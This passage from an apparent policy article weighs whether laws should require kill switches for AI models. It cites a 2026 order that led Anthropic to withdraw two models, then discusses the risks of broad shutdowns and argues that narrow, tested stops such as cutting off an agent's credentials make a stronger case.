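Supporters of a legal duty can point out that companies have promised little voluntarily. The German broadcaster DW noted in July 2026 that several large technology companies had agreed to show new AI tools to US authorities before release. That agreement does not require a kill switch and would not stop a model that is still in testing. Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or deployment but not for halting a model already running. A legal duty could also make companies work out in advance which accounts an agent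 uses and whom to call, since there may be no time to do this during an emergency.

The main argument against mandated kill switches is that stopping a system can do harm, especially if the stop is broad. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. The government used export-control powers rather than a kill-switch law, but the case shows that a limited order can affect far more users than it covers when the company cannot apply it selectively.

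A central switch would also attract attackers, because anyone who stole access to it could shut down a service that hospitals or power companies rely on. A government could misuse it against a company it disliked. A vetoed 2024 California bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A switch controlled by the developer also would not stop copies of a freely downloadable model on other people's computers.

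These objections are much weaker for narrow stops. A mistaken order to cut off one agent's credentials may delay some invoices, while one that shuts down a widely used model could interrupt work for millions of people. The case for requiring companies to maintain and test narrow stops is therefore stronger than the case for giving officials a general power to shut down models. If officials do get that power, the law should specify what evidence they need, who reviews the order and how service resumes.
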